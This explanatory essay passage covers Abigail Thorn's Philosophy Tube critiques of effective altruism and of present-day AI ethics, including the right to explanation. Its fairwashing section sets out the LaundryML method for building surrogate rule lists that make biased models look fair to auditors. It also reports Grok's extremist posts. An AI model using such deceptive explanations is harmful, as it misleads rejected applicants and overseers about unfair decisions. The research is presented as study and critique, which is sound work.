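The hardest objection for Thorn to answer came from a forum member who said she had left out the harm done by waiting. Money spent on changing the system can't be spent on preventable disease, so some people will die who could have lived. That may be worth it if the new system saves more people later, but Thorn would have to argue that it would, and the member found no such argument in the video. Another viewer rejected the choice and wanted to overthrow oppressive structures while using the existing ones to reduce suffering.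 This is sensible as politics, but a donor with a fixed sum still has to decide how much to give to each.

### Who gets to decide

Thorn's final argument follows from the problem of measurement. When nobody can prove which action would do the most good, somebody has to judge, and she thought it was usually people with standing in business. She used this to explain why Westerners run so many of the movement's top-rated charities. MacAskill and Ord write a great deal about progress and human potential, she said, but "they say almost nothing about who gets to define those concepts".

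She also quoted the writer Anthony Kalulu, who claimed there was "no chance" that someone in abject poverty would say an effective altruist charity had helped them more than the traditional aid agencies. Forum members thought this was one of her weakest points. One commenter cited GiveDirectly, which sends cash directly to poor households, as a clear counterexample. Even if Kalulu were right, his test would measure size more than effectiveness, because the movement's charities have much smaller budgets than those agencies and fewer people will have encountered them.

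On the larger question, *Some Reflections* pointed to Ord's "long reflection", his proposal that humanity should first make itself safe from existential risk and then take its time deciding what sort of future it wants. MacAskill doubts that this will happen but treats it as an ideal to approximate. The post therefore argued that most longtermists are trying to ensure that there is a future for anyone to shape, a goal that people with quite different visions could support.

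This is a good answer to the suspicion that Ord has already planned everybody's future, but it is less convincing about the present. Before any long reflection can start, somebody has to decide which dangers come first, how much suffering to accept in the meantime and when humanity is safe enough to begin. Thorn was asking about these decisions, and the writer agreed that MacAskill's book could have used a chapter on them.

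Several viewers also complained that she had left out animal welfare, one of the movement's main causes. Effective altruists' campaigns against factory farming, a large and profitable industry, are hard to reconcile with her portrayal of a movement whose ideas suit business.

Thorn finished by asking whether people should work within existing structures or overthrow them, and said she would never tell anyone to join or not join the movement. One forum member found this neutrality hard to believe after so much criticism. Another called the video one of the better critiques they had seen.

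### Two harsher critics

Crary shares Thorn's worry about systemic change but thinks better measurement can't resolve it. In her view, effective altruists try to compare everyone's wellbeing from a detached, universal standpoint, which hides injustices that can only be understood through their history. She is not persuaded when MacAskill writes that solving climate change requires companies like Shell to go out of business, because he then recommends donating to effective non-profits. Thorn asks effective altruists to take neglected questions seriously, while Crary thinks their method prevents them from answering those questions. Crary's position is more consistent, but it gives a donor choosing between two clinics very little guidance.

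Gwilym David Blunt, who lectures in international relations at the University of Sydney, makes an argument closer to Thorn's last one. In *Effective Altruism, Longtermism, and the Problem of Arbitrary Power*, he asks readers to imagine a billionaire who offers them a much better life if they become his slave and promises never to use his power against them. Blunt would refuse, because a right that depends on someone else's goodwill is only a privilege. He objects to large-scale philanthropy for the same reason, however well the donor behaves.

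The comparison is too strong for many gifts, since a family that accepts a mosquito net doesn't become anyone's property. It works better for a foundation large enough to set health policy for people who never agreed to its help. Thorn asks whose vision of the future is heard, and Blunt gives a reason to care about the answer even when the vision is a good one. Blunt also noted that effective altruist organisations had not adopted Cremer's reforms when he wrote.

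### What has happened since

Bankman-Fried had not yet stood trial when the video came out. A jury later convicted him of fraud, and he is serving a 25-year sentence. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction on 12 June 2026, the same week he applied for a presidential pardon, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction* reported that he then petitioned the US Supreme Court, disputing an $11 billion forfeiture order and the use of evidence about victims' losses. He filed the petition on 10 September, and the government's response was due on 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried's $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026).

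MacAskill has continued to speak for effective altruism and to answer questions about FTX. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he discussed what the movement's leaders should learn from the scandal and which dangers of AI lie outside the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue what people intend or value. He also discussed whether AI should become the movement's central or even only focus, a question effective altruists were then debating. Thorn had earlier criticised him for giving AI too little space in his book.

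## Her videos on artificial intelligence

Thorn's first videos on artificial intelligence were about whether a machine could have a mind. TheTVDB lists an early one on a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. This was presumably the Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers messages in Chinese by following a rulebook, so people outside think he understands them. In autumn 2015 she asked whether computerised minds were feasible. She returned to minds and brains in 2018, after following a discussion between the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and the longevity campaigner Aubrey de Grey.

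By then she was also asking what companies and governments do with the technology. She lectured to students in The Hague on the ethics of using AI in warfare. In her 2018 video on self-driving cars, she started from the trolley problem, the puzzle about diverting a runaway tram to kill one person instead of five, then asked whether we should be more critical of companies like Uber. "Data", a later video written as a dialogue, is about data mining, or searching large collections of records for patterns. Early in 2023 she discussed transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body. Her fullest treatment of AI came the same year.

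### Setting alignment aside

Philosophy Tube's *AI is an Ethical Nightmare* (2023) begins with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental tasks. Thorn describes it as a "digital consciousness" that might decide to get rid of humanity. An AGI wouldn't have to be conscious to be dangerous, since the danger would depend on its abilities and goals.

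She notes how much money and anxiety go into the alignment problem, then sets it aside because AGI "does not currently exist", promising to come back to it. The published transcript stops at 11 minutes 25 seconds, before she returns to the subject, so this account leaves out any conclusions she reached about alignment.

Thorn discusses AI systems already in use, such as facial recognition security systems, text and image generators, and software that assesses people for parole, jobs and credit. She considers two ways to make them ethical: "build it better" and "police it better".

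### Build it better

Thorn divides an automated decision into two steps, a distinction she credits to a data scientist. First the model makes a prediction, for instance that an applicant deserves five out of five. Then somebody, or the software itself, allocates something, such as a job, based on that prediction.

Her example is a recruitment tool that Amazon tested and scrapped. By her account, it learned from ten years of applications to the company, most of them from men, and began to mark women down. If the tool's predictions are at fault, more varied data might help. If the allocation of offers is at fault, the company can add a rule that women get 30% of the offers when they send 30% of the applications. Thorn sums up this hopeful view as the line of code "if evil, then don't."

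The first fix would help less than it seems, because a model trained on past hiring learns whom Amazon used to choose, and they may not be the people who would have done the job well. More data of the same kind would reinforce that preference.

Thorn raises her own doubt with the example of a university that wants to give scholarships to the students most likely to succeed. Students of colour drop out more often there because of racism among the staff, harassment by campus police and a lack of affordable housing. Race therefore helps predict who will finish, though the students are not to blame.

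An invented example shows the conflict. Suppose 140 white students and 60 students of colour apply for 100 scholarships, and half of each group have strong school records. White students with strong records have a 90% chance of finishing, and those with weaker records have a 70% chance. The chances for students of colour are 60% and 40%, respectively.

| How the university chooses | Offers to white students | Offers to students of colour | Expected to finish |
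|---|---|---|---|
| Highest chance of finishing | 100 | 0 | 63 + 21 = 84 |
| Offers in proportion to applications | 70 | 30 | 63 + 18 = 81 |
| The same offers, once strong students of colour also have a 90% chance | 70 | 30 | 63 + 27 = 90 |

The most accurate model gives no scholarships to students of colour, even those with strong records. The proportional rule gives them 30 scholarships and leaves the university with three fewer graduates. Leaving race out of the model leads to the same 100 offers in this example, but makes the predictions worse. The model would give everyone with a strong record an 81% chance, which is too low for the white students and too high for the others.

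Thorn prefers the fairer result, but says that "now we're not talking about technology, we're talking about political philosophy". People disagree about what kind of society they want, and programmers can't settle that for them. She sees the same problem in an image search for "CEO", which can show mostly men, as in real life, or reflect the world we would like to live in. She jokes that in her version of that world, CEOs of all genders are sent to the guillotine.

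The last row of the table suggests another answer. The university has to choose between accuracy and fairness only while it keeps driving students out, and it could improve both by dealing with its own staff and police. That won't help every organisation, since a bank can't easily fix the causes of a borrower's poverty, but Thorn's university controls much of what its model treats as a fact about the students.

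### Police it better

No system will be perfect, so Thorn's second remedy is to give people some recourse when one goes wrong. She compares a rejected applicant to Josef K. in Franz Kafka's *The Trial*, whom the courts arrest and execute without telling him why. The automatic captions garble the name of the philosopher she credits, but she almost certainly means Kate Vredenburgh of the London School of Economics (LSE), who opens *The Right to Explanation* with the same story.

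Vredenburgh bases the right on what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent your interests to decision-makers and to adjust your behaviour to their rules. People can plan around rules they know and contest a decision when they know the reason for it. One of her examples is a complex, proprietary model that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. Teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. Her argument also applies to ordinary bureaucracies, which she thinks can be just as opaque.

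Other philosophers reject the conclusion. *No right to an explanation* argues that people have no such right in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation. Vredenburgh's own test requires explanations to protect people better than the alternatives would, and a quick human review might do more for someone wrongly refused a loan. But an appeal is hard to write if you don't know why the loan was refused, so the review would probably work better with an explanation.

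Thorn next asks what kind of explanation a company should give. It could publish its code, which would help almost nobody, or explain each decision, which takes time. She thinks the most useful kind is a counterfactual explanation, which tells people what they could have done differently to get the result they wanted. For example, a company could tell an applicant that they would have got the job if they hadn't misspelled its name.

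She also says that people in the EU already have a legal right to an explanation. That was debatable in 2023. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* describes a legal controversy over whether this amounts to a right to explanation, and Vredenburgh called such a right only "arguable".

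The EU's Court of Justice largely supported Thorn's position in its February 2025 ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had turned a customer away after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer could demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company might meet this duty by saying how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to Thorn's counterfactual explanation. Companies can still ask a court or regulator to weigh their trade secrets against the customer's rights.

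The EU's AI Act also provides for explanations of certain decisions that rely on high-risk systems. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (2025) considers how the two laws could help people whose cases are heard by courts that use opaque AI. Thorn had singled out the use of such AI in courts because people may stop trusting a court they can't understand.

### Fairwashing

A counterfactual explanation is useful only if it is true, but many AI systems are black boxes, so complicated that even their makers can't say why they produce a given result. One solution is to build a surrogate model, a simpler system that imitates the original and is easier to understand. Thorn compares this to police hiring actors to re-enact a crime. The re-enactment shows what probably happened, but it may be wrong.

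The explanation may also be dishonest. Thorn imagines a company that deliberately builds a "racism machine" to choose its staff, then uses a surrogate to give rejected candidates innocent-sounding reasons. This is fairwashing, which means making an unfair automated decision look fair by giving a misleading explanation. She says the scientists who named it in 2019 did this with a surrogate called LaundryML.

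In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) trained random forests, a standard type of model, rather than building a deliberately racist one. They used two sets of real records that researchers already knew to be biased. The models trained on 1994 US census data predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year, and the test concerned gender. Those trained on records of offenders in Florida predicted who would reoffend within two years, and the test concerned race.

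LaundryML is the program that searched for the surrogates. It saw the black box's decisions about a "suing group", people who might demand an explanation, and looked for short lists of if-then rules that would reproduce them. It gave each list a score, where lower was better:

score = (1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Disagreement is the share of people for whom the rules and the black box give different answers. Unfairness is the gap between two groups in how often they get a given prediction. Raising β makes the program give more weight to looking fair and less to matching the black box, while λ penalises long lists of rules. The program produced 50 lists for each setting, and a dishonest company could choose whichever suited it.

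For the census records, the black box had an unfairness of 0.13, a gap of 13 percentage points between men and women. The best surrogate cut this to 0.058 and still matched the black box's decisions for 90.8% of the people. For the Florida records, unfairness fell from 0.17 to 0.080, but the surrogate matched only 74.8% of the decisions. Aïvodji and colleagues also tried explaining one decision at a time. For every rejected woman they tested in the census data, they found a list of rules that gave the same decision and showed no unfairness among people similar to her.

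Thorn is right about the danger, but it takes less bad intent than she suggests. A company can buy an ordinary model, train it on biased records and discover the problem only when someone complains. It can then choose from respectable explanations, most of which match its decisions.

The Florida surrogate disagreed with the black box on about one person in four, which might expose it. Aïvodji and colleagues also noticed that their surrogates matched the black box slightly less well on people outside the suing group, and thought this might help to detect them. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) made that look unlikely. In it, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues tested four sets of records and four kinds of black box. Surrogates made for one group worked about as well on other people, and even on other models. They could halve the unfairness and still agree with the black box more than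 90% of the time on three of the four sets, and more than 81% on the Florida records.

An auditor who can see the decisions has a simpler defence, which is to count how often each group gets a favourable result. This reveals the gap of 13 or 17 points without any explanation from the company. A single rejected applicant can't do that, and Thorn says they probably lack the time and expertise to prove anything. Vredenburgh's proposal partly addresses this problem, because she wants free experts to provide explanations that cover whole populations. The European ruling also helps, at least on paper, because rules that merely reproduce a company's decisions are not the principles it actually applied.

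### Can alignment wait?

Thorn's first example weakens her reason for leaving alignment until later, because it is a small alignment failure that happened without AGI. Amazon presumably wanted the best applicants, but its tool favored those who resembled the men the company had hired before.

Chatbots have since failed more publicly. The Prindle Institute's *Grok, Is This True?* recounts how Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in 2025. Earlier, it had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when replying to posts about topics such as baseball. When users asked why, Grok said its creators had told it to accept the claim as true, though a chatbot's account of its own instructions is poor evidence.

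If nobody at xAI wanted such posts, the company had failed to align a product that the public was using. If somebody did, the chatbot was following instructions and whoever gave them was at fault. Thorn's political question about whose idea of a good society a system should serve matters most in the second case, because better alignment alone would only make the system follow that person's instructions more reliably.

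People who want work on both problems now can therefore accept most of what she says about present harms. They disagree with her about timing. If learning to control very capable systems takes years, researchers have to begin before those systems arrive, and today's failures give them something to study. Philosophers have begun this work. In an October 2026 article for the Prindle Institute, Aaron Schultz examined Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. He drew on Aristotle to distinguish doing the right thing from doing it for the right reasons. LaundryML shows why this distinction matters outside philosophy, since its surrogates often gave the same answers as the black box for quite different reasons.

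The same department can also do both kinds of work. Weinberg (2026), in *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives*, reported that Vredenburgh's department at LSE had received $5.3 million for a group that will mainly study the largest challenges from transformative AI. But a grant of that size for future problems partly supports Thorn's complaint about where the money goes.

University of Southampton's *The Sense and Nonsense of AI Ethics* is sceptical of prioritising either bias or extinction risk. It accepts that bias is a problem but doesn't consider it urgent. It also notes that the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio put the risk of extinction at 20% or more, and asks whether this is more serious than climate change, another pandemic or nuclear war. If their estimate is roughly right, the risk of extinction is plainly more serious, so a sceptic has to show that the estimate is wrong.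 The view that bias isn't urgent is hard to reconcile with parole decisions, where a skewed prediction can keep someone in prison.

### Since 2023

Thorn does not seem to have returned to the subject at length since 2023. None of the later videos listed on TheTVDB or Episode Calendar is mainly about AI. The closest is her 2024 monologue on social media and democracy, in which she argues that the platforms have reorganised the economy around "surveillance capitalism", the business of profiting from data about people's behaviour. The chapter list for Current Affairs' *Abigail Thorn of Philosophy Tube on Parasocial Relationships* (2026) has no segment on AI.

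The instructor of an introductory AI course, who needed to rest their voice, showed the 2023 video to the class as a *Guest Lecture* and asked students how it had changed their description of AI and its main ethical problems. The course page describes Thorn as "an established expert in AI" and links to a 2017 talk, probably the one in The Hague. The description is generous, since her degrees are in philosophy and acting, and she told viewers of the Hague talk that she had been nervous because she hadn't given many lectures.
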